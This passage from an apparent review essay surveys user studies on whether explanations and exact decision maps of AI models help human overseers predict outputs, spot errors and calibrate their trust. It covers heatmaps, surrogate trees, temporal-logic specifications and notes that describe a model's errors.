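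Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger set of experiments, with 1,150 participants and three real-world scenarios. They tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model, and found that each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, the experiments showed no clear link between how correct an explanation was and how well people predicted. On some datasets, people did worse with the more correct explanations. However, the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so people could have done better with a less correct explanation because it was easier to read.

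Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, showed some people part of a different kind of map. Their classifier sorted photographs by whether they were about baseball. The team compressed the 4,096 numbers that the network computed for each photograph into two, which placed every photograph on a flat chart. The 149 participants had to predict how the classifier would label a photograph, and some of them also saw its four nearest neighbors on the chart.

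In the last block of 20 photographs, people who saw the neighbors averaged 14.3 correct predictions, compared with 12.8 for those who did not. The difference is clear, but someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14. Seeing the neighbors also unexpectedly made participants worse at labeling the photographs themselves. Their accuracy fell from about 99 percent to about 93 percent, which is worrying because overseers need to recognize the right answer as well as predict the machine's.

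### Varying how correct an explanation is

None of these experiments varied only the correctness of an explanation. Baer and colleagues did this with 200 people and a simulated classifier whose correct explanation they knew in advance.

Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points. One stretch of 30 points had either an added peak, which made the line Class A, or an added valley, which made it Class B. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the decisive stretch was hard to spot. A heatmap, a colored overlay, marked the part of the line that the classifier had supposedly used. It marked the decisive stretch for one group, but for the other three the experimenters shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the marked area overlapped with that stretch. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four groups.

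Everyone practiced on 20 lines and learned the classifier's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines with no feedback. Half of the lines belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50 percent on average.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average score | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
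| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Large errors in the heatmap clearly lowered scores, by 8 points when correctness fell from 85 to 70 percent and by 15 points when it fell from 100 to 70. Reducing correctness further to 55 percent made no meaningful difference, probably because most people in the 70 percent group were already close to guessing.

The step from 100 to 85 percent matters most for choosing between an exact account and a nearly exact one, but the result was inconclusive. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues had set the threshold for a loss that mattered at 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. The interval includes both losses larger than that and no loss at all.

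Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 scored at least 80 percent, while many of the rest scored close to 50, a split that the averages don't show. Nobody in the 70 and 55 percent groups scored above 75. A more correct heatmap thus increased the number of people who learned to predict well, rather than raising everyone's score by a similar amount.

Even in the top group, only 14 of the 51 people could describe the rule correctly afterward. Twelve of those 14 were among the 23 who had scored at least 80 percent. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some may have found the rule hard to put into words, but others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the classifier. Some people could therefore predict the classifier without being able to explain it, as Speith and colleagues' clusters of abilities would suggest.

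It is not clear why so many people failed with a fully correct heatmap. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the line underneath, when asked for the classifier's rule. Some may have thought the colors were the answer. Others may not have tried very hard, which is difficult to check in an online study.

### Why a heatmap is weak evidence about a map

A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced the classifier in one case, but not how those parts determine the class. Participants had to work out that a peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. A complete account would have included that rule, and most of the people who scored near 50 percent might have done much better if they had been told it. The experiment therefore shows that a correct clue is often not enough for people to discover a rule, but it does not show how well they would predict if they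 had the rule.

The lines that participants saw did not fully determine the simulated classifier's output, so there was no exact map from lines to classes. Two identical lines could in principle belong to different classes if their decisive stretches were in different places, just as the A320's "-32" could lead to two different descents. The heatmap supplied the missing information by showing where the decisive stretch was. An ordinary classifier's input determines its output, so someone with an exact map needs nothing else to predict the output.

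Correctness also means something different for a heatmap than for a map. A heatmap with 85 percent overlap still shows most of the decisive stretch, and a person who knows the rule can often get the answer from it. A map that agrees with the classifier on 85 percent of cases gives a definite answer every time, so someone who followed it perfectly would be wrong on the other 15 percent. The scores of people with heatmaps of varying correctness therefore can't be used to estimate how people would do with maps of varying accuracy.

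The experiment also had no group without a heatmap. People in the 70 and 55 percent groups may have scored near chance because their heatmaps gave them little information, or because the heatmaps drew their attention to the wrong place. In the second case, they might have done better without a heatmap.

### Rules for a whole model

More recent work has tested explanations that cover a whole model. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the outputs of a small neural network. The network used six measurements to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The labels read only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms helped little.

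Some participants received a decision tree two or three comparisons deep. Others received weights to multiply by the measurements and add up, and a third group saw the tree on some trials and the weights on others. Both explanations were surrogates, which agreed with the network on 90 percent of the test cases. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory, and learned the network's answer after each one.

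People predicted the network correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine when they could see the tree. When they relied on memory, they were correct 63.9 percent of the time for both, which is 11 to 15 points lower. In an earlier study with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues found that one student remembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56, and another could not always recall which measurement to check.

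People who used the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Many of them seem to have remembered only which measurements pushed the answer up or down, which is easier than recalling the branches of a tree. On the wine data, they scored 72.3 percent from memory, more than 8 points above the people who had learned the tree. On the mushroom data, where the relationships were less linear, people with the tree in view scored 78.7 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for people with the weights in view.

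Because the tree agreed with the network on 90 percent of cases, it is possible to estimate how much an exact tree might have helped. Suppose a person's answer matches the tree's with probability q, whether or not the tree is right. There are only two possible answers, so a person who misreads a wrong tree ends up with the right one. The expected score is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A score of 78.7 percent gives a q of about 0.86, so the same person would have scored about 86 percent with an exact tree that was just as easy to read.

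| Condition | Actual score | Estimate with an exact tree and the same reading errors | Score with the actual tree and no reading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, tree in view | 78.7% | 86% | 90% |
| Wine, tree in view | 74.8% | 81% | 90% |
| Either, from memory | 63.9% | 67% | 90% |

On these estimates, exactness would have added 6 or 7 points for people who could see the tree and 3 or 4 for those working from memory. Perfect reading and recall would have added more in every condition. Exactness helps less as people make more mistakes, because someone who cannot apply a tree reliably gains little from a better one. The estimates tend to overstate the benefit of exactness, since an exact tree for a neural network would usually be larger and harder to read.

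The estimates also apply only to people who passed a screening test on the interface and the explanations. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed it. A hospital could train its nurses for longer than an online experiment allows, but it could not exclude half of them.

### Where exactness should matter most

Rawshan's participants also had to flip the network's output by changing one measurement. This task, which resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test, was much harder than forward simulation. On the wine data, people who had learned the weights succeeded 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for those who had learned the tree.

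One cause may be that the tree put the network's decision boundaries in the wrong places. A person who reads a threshold off the tree and moves a measurement just past it will not change the network's decision if the network's boundary is further away. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how their participants reasoned, and found that the simulated changes worked more often when they went well past the threshold. They concluded that the boundaries in the explanations differed substantially from the network's.

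A surrogate can agree with a model on most ordinary cases and still be a poor guide to how far an input must change. Under the surrogate rule for the two-unit network, the alarm sounds whenever y exceeds 0.5. The alarm is silent at the point (0.2, 0.4), and someone who trusts the surrogate would raise y to 0.55 to set it off. It would stay silent, because the network's boundary at x = 0.2 is at y = 0.8, a threshold the exact rule gives directly. An overseer who needs to know how close a patient is to setting off the alarm therefore has more to gain from an exact map than one who only needs to predict the next output.

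Other recent experiments have looked at policies, the rules by which an agent such as a robot chooses an action in each situation. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) lists three common ways to explain a whole policy: approximating it with a simpler model (a surrogate), extracting rules from it, and showing examples of what the agent does. A surrogate is inexact, and a set of examples leaves out most situations. Extracted rules could be exact, but some methods infer them from the agent's past behavior, so they may not hold in other situations.

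*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two summaries of how a group of agents behaves. One described each agent separately, and the other also showed how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which events were certain or merely possible. People answered more prediction questions correctly with the second summary. Because the summaries covered different information, the result supports including the information that the task requires, whether or not the summary is exact.

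*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people predict a robot's behavior better after explaining it to themselves and seeing examples of mistakes. In one task, a robot taxi delivers a package on a grid of twelve squares while avoiding mud and passing through recharge stations. Participants then predict what it will do in layouts they have not seen. A computer could easily work out the taxi's action in every square of a given layout, so researchers could use the same task to test whether an exact map improves prediction.

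No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an exact map with an approximate one of the same system. A simple first experiment could teach one group that the two-unit network's alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.5, and another group the exact rule, that it sounds when y exceeds both 0.5 and 1 − x. On random inputs, people who applied the first rule perfectly would be right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the exact rule. But the exact rule requires a subtraction and a second comparison, and if people using it made mistakes on more than one input in eight, they would do worse than a group that applied the simpler rule perfectly.

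## When a complete description is too much to use

An exact description helps people only if they can use it without making too many mistakes. This can be difficult if the description is long, if drawing a conclusion from it takes a lot of reasoning, or if the relevant part is hard to find in time.

A description can impose one of these burdens without the others. A printed table of the ward alarm's 11,781 readings runs to many pages, but using it takes no reasoning, because the nurse only has to look up the patient's heart rate and saturation. The alarm's rule and the workings of its silence button fit in three or four sentences, but she has to reason from them to learn whether a patient's saturation could stay below 88 for five minutes without an alarm. Each press of the button silences the alarm for another two minutes, so three well-timed presses would keep it silent that long. Even if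 a manual gives that answer on page 40, it won't help her unless she finds it while the patient's saturation is falling.

A change that makes a map easier to use in one way may not help in another. For example, merging regions makes the map shorter, but the nurse would still have to work out the answer about the five minutes herself.

### Short descriptions that people misjudge

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, such as "at every step from 1 to 30, stay at least two squares away from a red player". Engineers use it to state exactly what a robot is allowed to do. Researchers often call such specifications interpretable, but *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

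Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The specification was exact, because every possible plan either obeyed it or broke it.

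Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win. If P is the set of plans that obey the specification and W is the set of plans that win, a specification is valid when

P is not empty, and every plan in P is also in W

They could judge a specification valid, invalid because no plan can obey it, or invalid because a plan can obey it and still lose. One that requires blue to reach the flag but not to bring it home would be invalid for the last reason.

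Participants each judged 30 specifications and were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33 percent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, so they had some reason to try.

Most of the errors came from specifications that allowed blue to lose. Participants misjudged these more than half the time, but they were usually right about the valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. An overseer who did the same would tend to approve systems she should reject.

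She might also not doubt her wrong answers, because participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Size, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either. If reading had been the main burden, the shortest specifications should have been much easier than the longest, so the results suggest that the difficulty was in reasoning about them. However, there was a slight trend toward more mistakes on larger specifications, and even the largest was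 short, so we can't infer from this experiment how people would handle book-length descriptions.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people with the reasoning. In their game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications, each 43 to 97 symbols long, were valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent.

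One group only read the specifications. The other two also had to draw example paths for the robot. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won, and before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these two groups, a computer rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
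|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew example paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew example paths that a computer checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But even if the gain of four or five points is real, people took roughly twice as long to achieve it and were still wrong about a third of the time.

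The exercise may have had a weakness, because three winning paths don't prove that a specification is valid. There may be a losing path that nobody drew, and one is enough to prove the specification invalid. When a specification was invalid, people who got it wrong were more likely than people who got it right to have supplied paths that obeyed it. They apparently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but never found the path that would have changed their answer. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would let it.

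These experiments test a harder task than forward simulation. The nurse predicting the next alarm has to apply a rule to one patient, while Siu's participants had to consider every plan a rule allowed. Overseers need both abilities, because someone has to decide whether a system is safe to use before anyone can supervise it.

### Longer and shorter versions of the same map

Comparing equally exact descriptions helps isolate the effect of length. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, gave each of 186 people one of three descriptions of the same classifier, which sorted vehicles approaching a military checkpoint into civilian and hostile. The classifier used three yes-or-no facts, which can combine in eight ways: whether there was more than one person in the vehicle, whether it was slowing down, and whether there was any other sign of a threat, such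 as an intelligence report.

The complete tree had eight endpoints, and every path through it included all three questions. The risk table listed the eight combinations of answers with a percentage for each, and a rule that anything above 50 percent was hostile. The sparse tree stopped as soon as the answer was settled. It classified a vehicle with more than one person in it as civilian, and a lone driver who did not slow down as hostile. It used other signs of a threat only for a lone driver who did slow down. All three versions were exact maps, but the sparse tree merged some of the cases that led to the same answer, leaving four endpoints.

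Participants studied their version for three minutes, then classified vehicles in simulator videos until they got every combination right five times in a row. About 15 minutes later, the experimenters asked them without warning to reproduce the description from memory.

| Measure | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of videos needed (minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
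| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average recall score | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| Perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The error rates in the main text are slightly different, but their order is the same. The versions differed only modestly in how fast people learned them and how accurately they applied them. They differed much more in how well people recalled them, especially the sparse tree and the risk table. Length may not be the only reason, since people with the table also had to remember percentages and a cutoff.

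Some people simplified the longer versions themselves. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported calling a vehicle hostile if the driver was alone and there was at least one other bad sign. Only one user of the sparse tree did this. This single rule is also exact, and it is shorter than the tree or table these people were given.

Almost none of the participants had military experience, and a system with eight cases is tiny compared with most neural networks. Still, if merging cases helps people remember eight of them, there is little reason to show an overseer an unmerged map of eight thousand.

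Tables can work well for some tasks. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared ways of presenting a classifier in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. According to Lage and colleagues, whose own paper is described next, people in that study were more accurate with decision tables than with the alternatives in a credit-scoring task, and preferred them. Keller and colleagues cite an older theory that could explain the difference, which is that tables suit tasks where people read off single values and trees suit tasks where they look for relationships. A nurse might do best with a table if she can keep the map beside her, but better with a small tree if she has to memorize it.

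In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. Participants used lists of rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines in one experiment and 1, 3 or 5 new concepts in another. Each new concept was a combination of conditions that participants had to work out before using the rule.

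Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. Going from the fewest to the most therefore added roughly 10 seconds for lines and 20 for concepts. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both subjects, but the effect of length was significant for only one.

Giving a concept its own name and definition, instead of writing its conditions out inside the rule, made people slower still, by about 8 to 13 seconds. On the ward, an engineer might define "unstable" as a saturation below 93 with a heart rate above 120, then write that the alarm sounds if saturation is below 88 or the patient is unstable. The nurse has to go back to the definition to use this rule, even though it looks simpler. The names on the MD-11's new display avoided this delay because the software had already applied the 289 rules and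 chosen one of the eight behaviors for the pilot.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people may have responded to difficulty by taking longer instead of making more mistakes. A nurse with a patient in front of her may not have the extra seconds, so she could make some of the mistakes that participants may have avoided by slowing down. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions.

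These figures may not hold far beyond ten lines. But if each line took a second, a map with four thousand regions would take more than an hour to go through, and one of the ACAS Xu slices, which has 30,000 or more linear regions, would take over eight hours.

How convincing a description seems is a poor guide to whether it is short enough to use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz and Kliegr, 2018) argues that, all else equal, people may find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one. If so, an overseer could find a long description persuasive without being able to use it.

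### When more detail helped and when it hurt

Some evidence favors fuller explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations, with explanations on paper of how a computer had chosen the songs. They varied the explanations' soundness, meaning how truthfully each part described the system, and completeness, meaning how much of the system the explanation covered.

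In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people given the soundest and most complete explanations achieved three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, while most of those given moderately sound and complete explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the moderate explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. People given sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. Those explanations covered in detail why the computer had picked each song, but included little about how the whole process worked.

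This result is suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. The fullest explanations were also much less complete than an exact map. The recommender combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and the sheet for each song showed only a few of them. Covering every stage of the process, including a flowchart of how the stages fit together, seems to have helped, but that is a different kind of completeness from listing every decision region. Participants also had up to two hours and nothing urgent to do.

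A much larger set of experiments found that a complete account can make people worse at prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot, while another used eight features. Both were linear formulas, so each had a single linear region covering every apartment. Some participants saw the formula, which described the model exactly apart from rounding, and others saw only its predictions.

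In the first experiment, people practiced on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who could see the two-feature formula did best, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. In principle, the eight-feature group could have calculated every answer, but few people can multiply and add eight terms in their heads. The people without a formula could only go by the practice examples, which seems to have worked better than attempting the calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new people gave the same result.

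The formula also made it harder to correct the model's mistakes. One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't adjust for this odd combination, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. That apartment was invented and had no true price, but people who saw the formula also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

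This is a difficulty for the argument for exact maps, because the formula contained the information people needed to spot the error. Anyone who thought about the $350,000 the model added per bathroom could see that it would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula this way to choose their unusual apartments. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

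The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, 800 people worked without first guessing the model's prediction, and half saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't see it. Both groups made larger corrections when they got the warning, and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

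A nurse studying a map on a screen could make the same kind of mistake. She might correctly work out that a saturation of 96 puts the patient in the silent region but not notice that the finger clip is loose.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Even a usable map won't help an overseer who decides that checking it is too much trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. When a task was hard to do alone or with only the AI's answer, people used explanations and accepted wrong answers less often than people who got no explanation. When the explanation was harder to understand, they used it less and accepted wrong answers more often. A bonus for doing the task well reduced this overreliance, and people were willing to give up some money to work with an AI whose explanations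 were easier to understand.

Overseers may therefore have to choose between an exact map and other ways of checking. The nurse can walk over and look at the patient in half a minute, and she will learn things that aren't on the map. She is more likely to use the map for something she can't easily check in person, such as whether the alarm would sound if a patient's heart rate rose overnight.

Explanations can also change how long people take to decide. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports how long clinicians took to decide on a case with a tool that gave a score, either alone or with an explanation. When they agreed with the tool, the median time was 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. When they disagreed, it was 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without it, though that difference was not statistically significant. The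 clinicians always saw the cases with explanations last, so practice may account for some of the time they saved. But the pattern is plausible, since someone who already agrees can glance at an explanation and move on, while someone who disagrees has to work out where it goes wrong. If it holds, a map would add the most time when an overseer is considering whether to step in.

### Querying a map instead of reading it

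Defenders of exact maps can reply that nobody has to read the whole map. An overseer could look up one input, examine one part of the map, or filter out the regions that don't concern her. A computer would do the searching, so the map's size would hardly matter.

Some evidence suggests that people can handle more detail when it arrives in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train a model. Some people saw all the details at once, and others revealed them step by step. Those who went step by step took in significantly more material than people who saw summaries but reported a similar mental workload. People who saw everything at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who saw summaries. However, the designers had decided what came next, so readers only had to keep going,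 whereas someone who queries a map has to think of what to ask.

People can miss an answer even when it is in front of them. One of Kulesza's participants had read the complete list of information available to the music recommender several times, then asked whether the computer could use a song's lyrics. She had to read the list again to see that it couldn't. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have. Kulesza and colleagues suggest putting the more general explanations in a layer that people can open on demand. But their participants seldom turned to the sheet that explained the whole process, although half of those who did could then describe it correctly.

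Filtering can even strengthen a false belief. Suppose all the nurse's patients have heart rates between 60 and 110, so she filters the map to that range. The block disappears, and the filtered map shows an alarm when saturation is below 88 and no alarm above it. The map is exact for the range she chose, and it matches her mistaken rule. If a patient's heart rate then rises to 130 while his saturation is 90, the alarm will still surprise her, even though she had what looked like proof of her rule. To choose a better filter, she would have to suspect that a fast heart rate matters.

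Zooming has the same difficulty. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs to the ACAS Xu network caused bad advice only at higher speeds, so an overseer could not have found the bad advice by zooming in on the original slice.

One way around this is to show only the borders near the current case. For a patient with a saturation of 90 and a heart rate of 115, a screen could show that the alarm will sound if saturation falls below 88 or the heart rate rises above 120. Because the computer finds these borders, the nurse can see one she didn't know about without having to ask. This should help her predict the next alarm, provided she looks at the screen. It would be less useful to someone deciding whether the alarm is suitable for the ward, since that depends on future patients.

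Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly propose using a second model to warn people when an input may be an outlier. In their experiment, they knew which apartments needed a warning because they had added those apartments themselves. A real warning system would miss some cases and flag others needlessly, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep paying attention to such a system.

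Computers can also do much of the reasoning. In Siu's game, a program could search for a plan that obeys the specification and still loses, then show it to the overseer so that she doesn't have to consider every plan herself. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such edge cases automatically. STL Debugger already produces examples of what a formula allows, which a user can compare with what she meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using the tool to revise the paper's own formulas for traffic situations. The researchers found it useful even with their backgrounds in logic, but this is a report of their own experience, not a test with other users.

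To search for a losing plan, the program needs a definition of losing, which is easy to give in a game. Hurley and colleagues contrast this with goals such as "complete the task safely", which people find much harder to turn into a precise condition. On the ward, a program could quickly list every input where the alarm stays silent at a saturation below 93, but someone would first have to decide that those are the cases to worry about.

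Comparing the map with an overseer's stated belief, as in the search for the smallest adequate mental model, demands less of her because she doesn't have to suspect a particular mistake. If the nurse says that the alarm sounds only below 88, a computer can immediately show her the block. This is probably the best kind of query for someone who is confident and wrong, as many of Siu's participants were, but it works only if she can say what she believes and takes the time to say it.

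A picture of a whole slice still has an advantage over any of these queries, at least for a specialist with time to study it. Sotoudeh and Thakur could see the band of "weak left" advice on their plot, but with only a query tool, they would have had to think to ask about it.

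## Does better prediction lead to better-placed trust?

Suppose an overseer can easily use an exact map to predict every output correctly. She still has to decide when to follow the system and when to override it. The argument for exact maps assumes that predicting well will help her decide. The two-unit alarm network is simple enough to test that assumption on paper.

The network sounds its alarm when y exceeds both 0.5 and 1 − x. Suppose it should sound the alarm whenever y exceeds 0.5. The surrogate rule is then always right, and the network is wrong wherever the two disagree. They disagree in the triangle on the left where y is above 0.5 but below 1 − x, which covers 12.5 percent of the square.

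The exact map shows the triangle as part of the silent region. The map has a border along the triangle's sloping side, where the output changes, but none along the bottom, at y = 0.5, because the network is silent on both sides of that line. The overseer needs both lines to find the errors, and the bottom one comes from knowing when an alarm is needed.

If inputs are spread evenly over the square, four overseers with the same map can get very different results:

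| What the overseer does | Outputs she predicts | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the network | 100% | 87.5% |
| Distrusts silence and overrides it every time | 100% | 50% |
| Overrides the network because she thinks an alarm is needed when x + y exceeds 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Overrides the network because she knows an alarm is needed when y exceeds 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The overseer who believes in x + y does worse than one who always accepts the network's answer, because she overrides it in a triangle on the right, where it was correct, and fails to correct its mistakes.

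An overseer who knew the right action everywhere would not need the network. Most overseers know it in some cases and can find it out in others with some effort, as the nurse does when she walks over to a patient. They need to know where checking is worthwhile, and the map does not show this because it does not mark the network's errors. An overseer who knew that the network's alarms are always right would check only the 62.5 percent of the square where it raises no alarm. If she also knew that it fails only where x is below 0.5 and y is above 0.5, she would check only that quarter of the square and catch every mistake.

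The map is much more useful to someone who can write down the right action as a rule, because a computer can then compare the rule with the map and find the triangle, just as it can find an overseer's mistaken beliefs. But engineers often train a network because nobody can write such a rule.

### Learning a model's errors from experience

Bansal and colleagues, who distinguished the error boundary from the decision boundary, also tested how well people learn an error boundary by working with a model. In their online game, a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object on an assembly line defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random, so players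 could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns an average of

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

Accepting therefore pays only when p is above 80 percent. Someone who accepted every output of the alarm network would earn an average of 1.5 cents per input. Someone who knew about the triangle and computed the answer only for inputs inside it would earn 3.5 cents. Predicting the network's outputs would not raise either amount, because players see the output before they decide.

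Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one group of objects, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when each object had more visible features. But for a given number of features, adding a condition that narrowed the group raised scores by making the errors more specific, even though the errors then took longer to describe.

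Marvin failed on all small circles, but one player took about 45 rounds to learn to reject both red and blue ones consistently. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those, then made another mistake on a red one. A one-sentence instruction could have prevented most of these mistakes.

Players found random errors much harder to learn. When Marvin failed only on objects in one group, the share of players who chose the best action rose toward 100 percent, even if Marvin was sometimes right about objects in that group. When Marvin instead failed on 85 percent of the objects in the group and 15 percent of the others, the share stayed near 50 percent.

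The payoffs may explain part of that difference. When Marvin was right 85 percent of the time outside the group, accepting its advice there earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there. Players who gave up on Marvin therefore lost little. The experimenters also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless work, so the results probably overstate people's ability to learn.

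Errors can look random even when the model is completely regular. Suppose the overseer of the alarm network can see y but not x. At y = 0.6, the network fails whenever x is below 0.4, so to her it seems to fail 40 percent of the time for no reason. At y = 0.9, it seems to fail 10 percent of the time. With an exact map, she could understand the pattern, but she still couldn't tell whether the network would fail on a given case, because she can't see x.

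People's knowledge of a model's errors can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make a team perform worse if the new model fails where people had learned to trust the old one. Engineers can recompute a decision map after an update, but they need new evidence about the right answers to find the new errors.

### Telling people where a model fails

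A more direct approach is to tell people about the AI's errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. For example, people might be told that the AI was 20 percent accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

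Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other. It was right on 22 of 30 overall, or 73 percent, although the experimenters told people the AI was 90 percent accurate.

On reviews and birds, people who saw the notes were more accurate than people working alone (the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 6 to 22 points for reviews and about 0 to 16 points for birds). They were not more accurate on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time. People who saw the notes were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without notes.

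The notes helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw the AI's answers without notes labeled these birds less accurately than people with no AI. Those who saw the answers with notes did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. They could tell the species apart, and the notes reminded them to look for themselves.

For the reviews, however, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the groups they described. This is surprising because there were only two possible labels, so someone who chose the opposite of the AI's label whenever a note appeared would have got 3 + 4 = 7 of those ten reviews right. Following the AI on the other 20 would have brought the total to 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. People with the notes averaged less than the AI's 73 percent. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether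 to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A person who finds a review convincing may be reluctant to call it fake because of a statistic.

The study also attributes part of the improvement to people relying more on the AI for items without notes. The evidence for this is weaker, because on those items the study reports significant differences only in comparison with people who had no AI.

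To write such notes by hand, someone must already have found the weak groups. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with a program that searches for groups of similar inputs on which people should rely on the model differently. A language model describes each group in words, and people learn these rules before they start work. The training made people more accurate at an image task, but not at answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model.

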